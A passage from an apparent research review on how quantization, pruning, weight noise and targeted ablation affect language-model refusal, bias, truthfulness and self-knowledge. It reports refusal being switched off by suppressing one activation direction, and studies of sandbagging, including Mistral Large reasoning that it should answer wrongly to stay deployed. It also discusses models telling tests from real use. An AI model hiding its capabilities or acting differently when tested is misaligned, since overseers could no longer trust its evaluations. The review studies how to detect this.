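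Ordinary test scores, like refusal, depend on the particular errors in the weights as well as their size. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with equally strong noise on multiple-choice questions, using two small models. The model with 1.7 billion weights scored 61.8% after rounding but 50.0% with noise. The one with 0.6 billion scored 35.1% after rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% with two different draws of noise. The paper notes that rounding sets 16% of the weights to exactly zero and that rounding errors depend on the weights. This could make the errors more consistent across layers than random noise, but the paper did not test that explanation.

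Activation noise seems a less important difference, since the smallest amount in Liu and colleagues' experiment had nearly the same effects as weight noise. The effect of model size remains uncertain. Kaya's full set of controls covers only two models, each with about 3 billion weights, and Peng and colleagues found a wider basin at 13 billion weights, which suggests that larger models may be less sensitive. Kaya also did not test the altered versions with random sampling.

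### Training on perturbed weights

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusal more robust by adding noise to safety training. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the usual way for 100 steps on 800 safety examples. They then added ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to improve a model by testing slightly altered copies of it.

At each step, the method adds a small amount of random noise to the weights and measures the loss, or how far the model is from the desired safe replies. It then subtracts the same noise and measures the loss again. If the loss is 0.32 with the noise added and 0.28 with it subtracted, training moves the weights slightly in the second direction. In symbols, the estimated slope is:

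g = [f(W + βv) − f(W − βv)] / (2β) × v

Here f is the loss, v is the random noise and β is its scale. Training moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to g. Whereas ordinary training measures the loss at the current weights, this method measures it only on noisy copies, so it favours weights for which the model still refuses after small changes to them.

Liu and colleagues define the robustness gap as the average loss of a model's noisy copies minus the loss of the model itself. They prove that one sufficiently small step reduces the expected gap if the loss is smooth and ordinary training has fully converged, though convergence is probably only approximate after 100 steps.

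In another version, they updated only the most sensitive layers. They chose the layers where the safety loss rose most when they added noise to one layer at a time, then rounded one layer at a time. The table shows attack success as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

| Damage | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After noisy steps, all layers | After noisy steps, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
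| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The noisy steps helped a little more and took only about 150 seconds, compared with 1,150 for the first stage. They also did better than ten extra steps of ordinary training. That comparison matters because any extra safety training might help.

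The results for 4-bit weights may be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues also chose layers by two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda, and applied the same noisy steps to those layers. Before rounding, the three resulting models all had attack success of 7.0%, and their perplexities differed by only 0.0002. After rounding to 4 bits, attack success was 9.0% for the layers chosen by sensitivity, 11.3% for SNIP and 13.7% for Wanda. Yet under the strongest weight noise in that comparison, attack success was 10.7% for all three.

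Liu and colleagues take the differences after rounding as evidence that the choice of layers matters. Kaya's results suggest that tiny updates may instead have changed how some weights rounded, giving each copy a different set of errors. Rounding several slightly altered versions of each model would help distinguish a real gain in robustness from a lucky set of rounding errors.

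## What happens to fairness and truthfulness?

Compressing weights to 4 bits changes many individual answers on fairness tests, but average scores improve about as often as they worsen. At 3 bits, some models guess where they used to say they couldn't tell, and many of those guesses are stereotypes. Models mostly still answer truthfully after rounding to 4 bits, though some 2-bit copies don't.

Most of the fairness evidence comes from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, give the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event. If the text doesn't say which one is the engineer, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man may reflect a stereotype. But if the text says the woman is the engineer, "unknown" is wrong. A fair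 model abstains, or declines to choose either person, only when the evidence is missing.

### More guessing at 3 bits

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested whether models abstain less after their weights are rounded. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini 12,148 BBQ questions whose right answer was "unknown". Each model answered every question five times at each of 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, for a total of 911,100 answers.

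The table covers questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype in five tries. It shows how many of them the rounded copy answered with the stereotype at least once, next to the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Newly stereotyped, 4 bits | Newly stereotyped, 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
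| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |

The paper's abstract says perplexity rises by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but its results show this only for Mistral. Phi's perplexity nearly doubled at 3 bits, so its general ability clearly suffered too. The 3-bit copies produced the new stereotypes consistently. The reported averages imply that they gave the stereotyped answer in about nine out of ten tries on the questions where their answers changed.

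Across the three models, "unknown" fell from 76.4% of answers to 63.1% at 3 bits, a relative drop of 17.4%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compressed models lose the ability to withhold judgement and fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. Their averages support the loss of abstention better than the return to stereotypes, because only half of the lost "unknown" answers became stereotyped answers, and the rest named the other person.

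Random guessing would produce a similar result. The last column of this table shows the result if a model answered 31% of the questions at random and the rest as before.

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits | 16 bits with 31% random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| The stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% | 14.5% |

Stereotyped answers exceeded the figure expected from random guessing by less than two points. Mistral is an exception. At 3 bits it chose the stereotype more than a third of the time, and random guessing among three options can't raise a lower rate above a third. Damage also reduced some existing bias. On questions where the original models nearly always chose the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6%.

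### More abstention after rounding

Other compressed models abstain more than the originals. Paxton and colleagues applied five kinds of rounding to ten models with 135 million to 12 billion weights and tested the copies on BBQ questions with and without evidence. Of the 50 rounded copies, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often than the original when the text contained the answer.

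The largest change came in an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B that rounded activations as well as weights. As a share of all questions, biased answers fell by 15.1 points, while wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points and correct ones by 11.3. Accuracy only fell from 43.3% to 42.9%, so correct answers on questions with evidence must have fallen by about 12 points. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B instead gave more biased answers and fewer wrong "unknown" answers in all 11 social categories.

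Whether the biased-answer rate rose or fell often depended on the wording of the prompt. The rate moved in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 copies. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) also reports small changes in both directions at 4 bits. On BBQ questions without evidence, the share of answers that named a person went from 8% to 6% in one model, from 33% to 31% in another, and from 61% to 67% in a third.

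Paxton and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option from questions that the models had answered with it. The forced choices followed nearly the same pattern across social categories at 16 and 4 bits, with correlations of 0.975 to 0.992. Rounding can therefore change how often a model abstains while leaving its underlying preferences largely intact.

### Lost norms or weakly held answers?

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 copies whose weights had been rounded, using 13 bias datasets. Only 11.4% of the changes in average scores were significant after correction for multiple tests, and these went in both directions. Individual answers changed much more. On one set of conversations, even when the average score hadn't changed significantly, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased.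 That figure may be too high, because a safety classifier labelled the replies, and on some open-ended datasets only 40–55% of the changes in its labels were real.

Answers the model was uncertain about flipped most often. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, where one option has all the probability, to 1, where every option is equally likely. Answers above 0.66 flipped 10–20% of the time on most datasets, while answers below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before rounding its weights, more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of flipping.

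Abstention can be very robust when a model gives it high probability. On SocialStigmaQA, where the models gave answers such as "can't tell" almost all the probability, fewer than 1% of answers flipped. On BBQ, the scoring method gave "unknown" almost no probability, and uncertainty clustered around 0.63, the value for an even split between two of three options. Most BBQ flips in this study were therefore probably changes from one guess to another, which provide little evidence about abstention.

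Rath and Maliakkal argue that their 3-bit models developed new biases, because the originals had never chosen the stereotype on those questions. However, they sampled answers at a low temperature, which makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. At their temperature of 0.3, a model that gives "unknown" a probability of 80% and the stereotype 20% would choose "unknown" 99% of the time, and would do so in all five tries on about 95% of such questions. It would count as unbiased on those questions despite giving the stereotype a 20% probability.

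Flips in weakly held answers explain the evidence so far at least as well as the loss of a norm against stereotyping does. Either way, users can be worse off, some more than others. Hua and colleagues found that biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in one 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, while biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in a copy of the 0.5-billion-weight model. These are the largest changes among many groups and copies, so chance probably contributed to them.

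### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A model that passes a multiple-choice test may still produce stereotypes in open-ended answers. Ferrara (2026, *QuantiBias*) gave Qwen3.6-27B open-ended requests in eight languages that left room for a stereotype. Even at 1.1 bits per weight, the model still refused about 98% of harmful requests and scored about 97% on BBQ questions that give no evidence for an answer. But an independent AI judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of the open-ended answers at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits.

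That rise is only about three extra stereotypes per 100 answers. Most tests in the study used between 740 and 1,920 replies at each precision, which would put the margin of error on the rise between 2.7 and 4.4 points. Ferrara calls the increase provisional. The independent judge also had no 16-bit replies to score, so it is unclear how much of the original 24% was due to compression. The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. A small model from the same family as the tested one found stereotypes in only 4.2% of answers at 5.2 bits, rising to 7.8% at 1.1 bits.

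A separate benchmark gives better evidence of harm. The share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% in the 4-bit copy to 23.0% in the 2-bit copy. With about 960 replies from each copy, that difference is too large to put down to chance. The increase is consistent with *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which, according to Ferrara's summary, found that aggressive quantization slightly increases stereotyping in generated text but lowers toxicity.

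Ferrara suggests that models learn refusals and unbiased multiple-choice answers firmly because post-training rewards these behaviours directly, but that it seldom rewards models for not volunteering a stereotype. This fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure how firmly the model had learned each behaviour.

### When performance doesn't predict reliability

UniComp scored compressed models on several kinds of reliability, each as a percentage of the original model's score. Truthfulness includes resisting misinformation and flattery, and fairness includes recognizing stereotypes and not favouring one group. Safety combines resisting misuse with not refusing harmless requests. Privacy includes not leaking personal data, and ethics mostly covers moral judgement.

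| Model and method | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, half the weights removed | 89 | 101 | 85 | 95 | 89 |
| Llama, Wanda, two of every four removed | 56 | 96 | 94 | 87 | 72 |
| Llama, AWQ, 4 bits | 91 | 98 | 68 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama, GPTQ, 4 bits | 93 | 84 | 77 | 92 | 99 |
| Llama, Minitron, fewer layers | 71 | 86 | 69 | 62 | 82 |
| Qwen, Wanda, half the weights removed | 94 | 77 | 58 | 108 | 98 |
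| Qwen, AWQ, 4 bits | 93 | 93 | 103 | 102 | 100 |
| Qwen, GPTQ, 4 bits | 94 | 87 | 72 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 96 | 72 | 124 | 95 | 95 |

von Rad and colleagues describe performance and reliability as decoupled. They ranked 17 compressed models by how much task performance each had kept, then compared that ranking with the reliability scores. Truthfulness, ethics and robustness to unusual inputs followed performance closely, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for fairness (0.36), privacy (0.33) and safety (−0.04) weren't significant. A developer who checks only accuracy will therefore learn something about truthfulness but very little about safety.

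With two of every four weights removed, Llama kept 96% of its safety score but only 31% of its reasoning score, so decoupling doesn't mean that reliability fails first. Seventeen models are also too few to rule out a moderate link, since the 95% interval for the fairness correlation runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.72.

The fairness scores are also hard to interpret. This badly damaged Llama scored 94, while the AWQ copy, which had lost almost none of its knowledge, scored 68. A model may look fairer because it is too damaged to express a consistent preference.

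### Truthful answers and internal knowledge

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label simple statements as true or false, such as whether a city is in a given country. The original Llama-3.1-8B was right on 97.2% of plain statements and 93.2% of negated ones ("is not in"). Its two 4-bit copies stayed within about two points of those scores. One 2-bit copy fell to 68.5% on plain statements and 49.4% on negated ones, which is no better than guessing. However, rounding Qwen2.5-14B to 4 bits with AWQ lowered its accuracy from 91.8% to 73.7% on pairs of statements joined by "and".

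TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, also has a version with written answers. An AI judge rated 60.1% of the original Llama's replies as truthful and 27.5% as informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. One 2-bit copy was about as truthful, at 59.7%, but 44.2% of its replies were informative, so it probably declined to answer less often. The 4-bit copies were slightly less informative than the original, which again suggests that compression doesn't consistently change how often a model declines to answer.

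Fu and colleagues tested whether the models still represented the truth internally by training probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In the upper layers, the probes were almost perfectly accurate for both the original Llama and a 4-bit copy. They stayed accurate even when a prompt told the model to lie and it gave false answers. Such prompts also made undamaged models give false answers, so compression didn't cause this gap between internal knowledge and answers.

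Heavy pruning weakens the model's internal signal of truthfulness. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025, *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*) removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda, then trained new probes and tested them on topics they hadn't been trained on. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.8% with a standard probe and from 93.2% to 85.6% with the most reliable one. Guessing would score 50%, so 69% and 82% of the above-chance accuracy remained, respectively.

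There is therefore no good evidence that a model's internal knowledge of the truth outlasts its ability to answer truthfully. Both survived 4-bit rounding in Llama, and pruning weakened the internal signal. Probing the 2-bit copy that could only guess at negated statements would be a more revealing test. If a probe could still separate true statements from false ones in that copy, the damage would have broken the model's ability to answer but left its knowledge intact.

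## Does a model's grasp of its own situation survive damage?

Researchers can't yet say whether a damaged model loses its grasp of its own situation before or after its other abilities. This grasp includes three abilities: working out what other people believe, knowing its own state, and recognizing a test. Changing a few well-chosen weights harms reasoning about other people's beliefs, but it harms other kinds of reading about as much. Compressed models can't report their own compression, but the originals are no better at describing their own weights. Random noise in the weights can make a model stop underperforming on purpose, but this needn't involve any understanding of the test. No published study seems to have measured whether damaged models can still tell a test from ordinary use.

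### What other people believe

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others think. In a typical false-belief question, someone finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but holds popcorn. A model should answer that the bag holds popcorn but that the person believes it holds chocolate. In the control questions, the person knows the truth, perhaps because they have looked inside.

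Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that matter most to these answers. They started from each weight's gradient, which measures how much the model's error on a question changes when the weight changes slightly. In a trained model, the gradients from different questions roughly cancel out, so the method averages their squares:

importance of a weight = average of (gradient)² over the questions

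If a weight has a gradient of 3 on one question and −3 on another, its average gradient is 0 but its importance is 9. Moving such a weight in either direction should do harm.

Wu and colleagues ranked the weights in each matrix and selected at most five in every 100,000. They left unchanged any weight that also ranked highly for predicting ordinary web text, and set the other selected weights to the average of the matrix's remaining weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing no more than about 30,000 of 8 billion weights lowered the average score on theory-of-mind questions from 60.6% to 50.9%, while perplexity rose only from 6.25 to 6.44. Changing the same share of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

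The results on the control questions suggest that this loss is not specific to theory of mind, although it appears to be. The table averages results over two kinds of false-belief question and six kinds of control question. The last row covers all 14 models that track word order the same way.

| Model | False belief, before | False belief, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
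| Llama-3-8B | 57.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 73.3% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 72.9% | 51.7% |
| Average of 14 models | 40.9% | 32.2% | 62.7% | 50.0% |

On average, false-belief and control scores both fell by about a fifth of their original values, and in nine of the 14 models the controls lost more points. A model can answer a control question by tracking where things are, because the person's belief matches reality, so damage that affected only theory of mind should have left most of those answers unchanged. Llama-3-8B does fit the idea of a specific loss, since its false-belief score fell by more than half and its control score by a tenth.

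The damaged models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. Their MMLU scores fell in most cases. The scores for business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies fell most, while those for global facts and high-school maths changed less or improved. Wu and colleagues see a link between the subjects that fell most and social reasoning, though spotting a logical fallacy doesn't require working out what anyone is thinking.

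Their analysis of the cause suggests a more general fault. The largest changes were in the two attention matrices that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. One matrix produces a query for the current token, and the other produces a key for each earlier token. The better a query and a key line up, the more attention that earlier token gets. Most of these models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions to account for word order.

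Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, which seems to absorb attention that no other token needs. At positions where the damage disrupted this pattern, the average angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, and both vectors became slightly shorter. By those averages, the match between them weakened by about a fifth. Attention then went to the wrong tokens, such as commas. Jamba, which does not use rotary position encoding, improved slightly after the same treatment, from 61.8% to 63.4%. The damage probably impaired the ability to find information in the prompt, which is needed to answer questions about the stories of bags and misplaced keys.

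The experiment also has two weaknesses that exaggerate the effect. Wu and colleagues tried 25 doses and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. Their random changes were a weak control, because a random choice of one weight in 100,000 will seldom include an important one. A better control would change the same number of weights, chosen for their importance to another task such as arithmetic, and check whether theory of mind survived.

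Theory of mind may rely on many of the same mechanisms as other kinds of language understanding. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared it with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on two general language tests did.

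Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside the models for units, single entries in a layer's output, that responded differently to two sets of similar stories. Only one set required the model to infer a belief, intention or other mental state. Earlier work with a small set of stories had found little sign of such units. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a much larger set and found causal evidence for them, along with what they call suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share mechanisms. If the two abilities do share mechanisms, damage aimed at theory of mind should also make a model worse at understanding hints and irony.

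### Whether the model knows it is compressed

Some people with brain damage are unaware of their own impairment, a condition called anosognosia. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether quantized models are similarly unaware. They made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding. They asked each copy whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its weights used. They used 240 versions of the questions, with the options in different orders, and the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

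The models' answers about whether they were quantized bore no consistent relation to the truth. The 8-bit copies answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B described itself as quantized more often, but the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Answers also varied widely with the quantization method. Showing a model some of its own writing didn't help, although people with anosognosia can become more aware of their condition by watching themselves on video.

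The 16-bit originals couldn't reliably describe their own state either, so the experiment doesn't show that self-knowledge is fragile.

The activations still contained the information. Izawa and colleagues gave the same questions to an original model and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the copy from these recordings. For each label, the classifier multiplies each recorded number by a fixed factor and adds up the results, then it picks the label with the highest total.

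The classifier's accuracy was at chance (33%) before the first layer, where the three versions were still identical. It rose to almost 100% after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% to the end of the model. The classifier did just as well when the researchers rescaled every activation vector to the same length, so the copies differed in more than the strength of their activations. The versions were much harder to tell apart by their writing. When the original model read replies from all three, a classifier trained on its activations identified which version had written them slightly less than 40% of the time.

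The near-perfect result is less surprising than it sounds, because each copy has one fixed set of rounding errors, which can shift its activations in a similar way on every question. Each shift may be tiny, but the classifier can combine thousands of them. It would probably learn to recognize a copy with fixed random noise just as easily, though Izawa and colleagues didn't test one. Their training experiments also showed that recognizing a particular copy is different from recognizing quantization in general.

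### What training did and didn't fix

Izawa and colleagues first trained the original models to identify quantization from text. The table gives the models' approximate accuracy after training, and the same accuracy rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Task | Guessing | After training | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the bit-width behind one text | 33% | 38% | 7% |
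| Pick which of two texts has a given bit-width | 50% | 61% | 22% |
| Pick which of three texts has a given bit-width | 33% | 60% | 40% |

The models learned to compare texts but not to judge one alone. When they saw texts from the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions side by side, they identified the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time but confused the other two. A user normally sees a reply from only one version, so this skill would be of little use in practice.

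Training the models to use their own activations worked much better, within limits. The researchers added the same adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the original model and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies, and trained it to make each version state its own bit-width. All three versions received identical prompts, so the adapter had to rely on differences inside the model. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on wordings not used in training.

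However, the adapter failed on copies made in other ways. It always answered "16-bit" when attached to 8-bit models made with AWQ or plain rounding. Accuracy dropped sharply even for GPTQ copies if the researchers changed how many weights shared a scale. Training on GPTQ and AWQ together didn't solve the problem. The models also became more likely to call themselves quantized or abnormal when they were neither. The adapter had evidently learned to match a few familiar error patterns to labels without learning what the patterns had in common.

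Izawa and colleagues suggest that models might do better if they could reason before answering, or if they learned what their unquantized state looks like and reported any departure from it. No one has tested either idea yet. Their results cover only quantization, so models might be better or worse at noticing missing layers.

### Noise that models do notice

Models can detect some disturbances to their own processing. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight models with 8 to 36 billion weights. Each model read two sentences, and the researchers disturbed its activations on one of them, either by adding random noise or by setting random entries to zero (dropout). They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right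 at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right.

Fornasiere and colleagues also tested whether the models picked the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. They asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of disturbance strengths, the models could locate the disturbance and still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. In another test, the models saw a single sentence and had to say whether it had been disturbed. Each model answered yes at most 12.6% of the time when there was no disturbance, and most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time under the strongest noise in the range.

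These experiments did not change the weights, which may explain the contrast with quantization. Noise on one sentence leaves the rest of the prompt intact for the model to compare it with. Rounding errors affect every token a quantized model processes, so it has no unaffected text for comparison. Izawa and colleagues' models likewise did better with several texts to compare than with one. A direct test would be to use quantized weights for only one sentence and ask the model to identify it.

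The pretrained version of Olmo-3.1-32B could already locate noise better than chance, so the ability doesn't depend on post-training. Every later version was right more than 95% of the time.

### Noise and deliberate underperformance

A model could hide a dangerous ability from its developers by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Tice and colleagues proposed exposing this by adding noise to the model's weights. If the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability, the model's score should rise before it falls.

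They added Gaussian noise of the same strength to every weight, without scaling it to the size of each matrix. The standard deviation went from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and they repeated the series with five different draws of noise, for about 500 noisy copies in all. They summarized the outcome with an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the model's score without noise and m is the best score of any noisy copy. If a model starts at 40% and its best noisy copy reaches 60%, the ratio m/b is 1.5. For models that were not deliberately underperforming, the ratio never exceeded 1.15.

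In most of the experiments, the model was simply told to do badly. When Phi-3-medium was told to answer school science questions wrongly, its ratio was 10.3, compared with 1.03 under normal instructions. The score rose in every combination of model and test where the model was told to do badly.

A second experiment gave Mistral Large a reason to underperform but no instruction to do so. The model was prompted to do its best work on written maths problems. It then read in a file that developers would not deploy it, and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic, if it scored above 5%. Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30.

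### Guesses, broken instructions and strategies

A high ratio can mean that hidden knowledge has come back, or only that the model has started guessing. A model that scores 5% on a four-option test must be avoiding the right answers, since random guessing would earn 25%. If noise makes it guess at random, its score rises fivefold without the model using any knowledge. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 could reflect a real recovery, such as a rise from 7% to 72%, or a shift to guessing, such as a rise from 2.4% to 25%.

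Taking the best of many copies also inflates the ratio. If 500 noisy copies guess on a test of 100 four-option questions, they will average 25 right, but the luckiest will typically get about 38, for a ratio of 1.5. Tice and colleagues told Mistral-7B to get about three quarters of its answers wrong, and its ratio on MMLU was also 1.5. Comparing that model with an ordinary one doesn't fully solve this problem, because the same number of lucky answers raises a high score by a smaller percentage.

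Guessing can't explain all the results, though. In one control, the researchers told Llama-3-8B to get at most a certain percentage right, and the model adjusted its score to the limit. Noise raised the score by more than 10% at every limit below 70%, including limits where the model already scored well above chance. With more draws of noise, the best scores of three underperforming models, including Llama-3-8B, kept rising, and the gains slowed only as the scores approached normal accuracy. Mistral Large wrote out its answers, so guessing would have produced almost no correct ones. A copy with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about once in 200,000 attempts.

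Noise does sometimes restore real performance, but it can do so without breaking a strategy. If a model has been instructed to answer wrongly, its scores can rise simply because it stops following the instruction. Instructions about length or keywords survive noise fairly well, but an instruction to give wrong answers also has to override the model's strong tendency to give right ones. In that case, the rise in scores shows that an unusual instruction is more fragile than the knowledge it suppresses.

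The same applies to models trained to underperform. Tice and colleagues tested a maths model trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, its ratio was 5.0, with a standard error of 1.7. Because its training had set when it should fail, the model didn't need to work out that it was being tested. A ratio of 5 could also mean a rise from only 2% to 10%.

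Mistral Large provides the best evidence of deliberate underperformance. One sample of its reasoning mentions the 5% limit and concludes that it should answer wrongly so that developers will still deploy it. The two noisy copies that solved every problem never mentioned the developers' note. Noise could have produced this result by making the model overlook the note, stopping it from drawing the conclusion, or weakening its tendency to seek deployment, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

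Removing a few words about monitoring from the prompt, without adding any noise, also disrupted the behaviour and restored the model's best performance. A behaviour this easy to disrupt would probably be fragile under noise whatever had produced it, just as answers with narrow margins fail early.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes a small replication with a different model and dataset, in which some draws of noise again raised the score. The model most often underperformed by skipping the reasoning and guessing, and noise could undo that simply by making the model write out its reasoning again.

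The method has done less well as a practical detector. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found it unreliable, with an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not.

### Whether a damaged model can recognize a test

No published study appears to have measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, while increasing noise, pruning or quantization step by step. The Mistral Large experiment comes closest, because the model's reasoning mentioned the wider consequences of its answers less often as the noise increased. But the model was told explicitly in its prompt that developers were testing it, so it didn't have to recognize the test.

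A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment. They also point out that some developers use dropout only in training, so a model that can detect dropout might use it as a clue that it is being trained.

Evaluation awareness could also affect measurements of other behaviours. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests more often when it suspects a test. If compression made it worse at recognizing tests, its measured refusal rate would fall even if it refused as often as before in ordinary use. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a study that measures only refusals couldn't rule it out.

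To test this directly, researchers could show increasingly damaged copies of a model a mix of transcripts from benchmarks and real conversations, and ask which were which. They would also need to give the copies a similarly difficult task on the same transcripts, such as identifying the topic or the user's level of expertise. If both scores fell together, the copies would just be reading less well, as the models in the theory-of-mind experiment seem to have done. Researchers would also have to check whether the copies still acted on what they recognized, since Izawa and colleagues' models contained information about their own quantization that they couldn't report.

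## What do targeted ablations and edits show about where behaviours are stored?

Targeted damage can remove one behaviour and leave most others working, but this rarely means the behaviour is stored in one place. Researchers have switched off most refusals by suppressing one direction in a model's activations, or by removing less than 3% of its weights. But many parts of the model contribute to that direction, and damaging the parts that seem most important sometimes does no more harm than damaging others at random. Single facts seem to be stored more locally, since changing one matrix can make a model's output place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. As these edits accumulate, they damage unrelated abilities.

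### What an aimed experiment can establish

Targeted damage, unlike random damage, can test whether a behaviour needs a particular part of the model. If switching off part A stops a model refusing requests but leaves its maths intact, refusal depends on A more than maths does. The evidence that the two behaviours rely on different parts is stronger if switching off part B breaks maths but leaves refusal intact, because then refusal can't simply be easier to break. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with brain injuries.

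A good experiment also needs a control, such as equal damage to parts of the model that matter for another task. The theory-of-mind experiment lacked such a control.

Even when removing a part cleanly eliminates a behaviour, the result shows only that the behaviour needs the part, not that the part stores it. A part needed for refusal might detect harmful requests, select refusal as the response, or produce the wording. Removing a part can also have no effect even though the model normally uses it, because other parts can compensate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

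### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a direction along which the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions differed. Suppressing this direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

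Other abilities barely changed. The table shows the percentage-point change in scores when the researchers removed the direction from the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
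| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Compression seldom causes such a selective loss. Only TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, and Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse. An imprecise estimate of the refusal direction also caused part of the drop. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to find refusal directions and reduced the drop by 40% on average.

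Arditi and colleagues say that the "refusal" direction could instead represent harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence. The direction also didn't fully control refusal. When the Llama 2 models had their default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, most attacks in one standard test still failed after the researchers removed the direction.

### A small share of the weights

A direction in the activations doesn't identify which weights store a behaviour. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for those weights in two Llama 2 chat models by scoring every weight for its importance to refusals and, separately, to following ordinary instructions.

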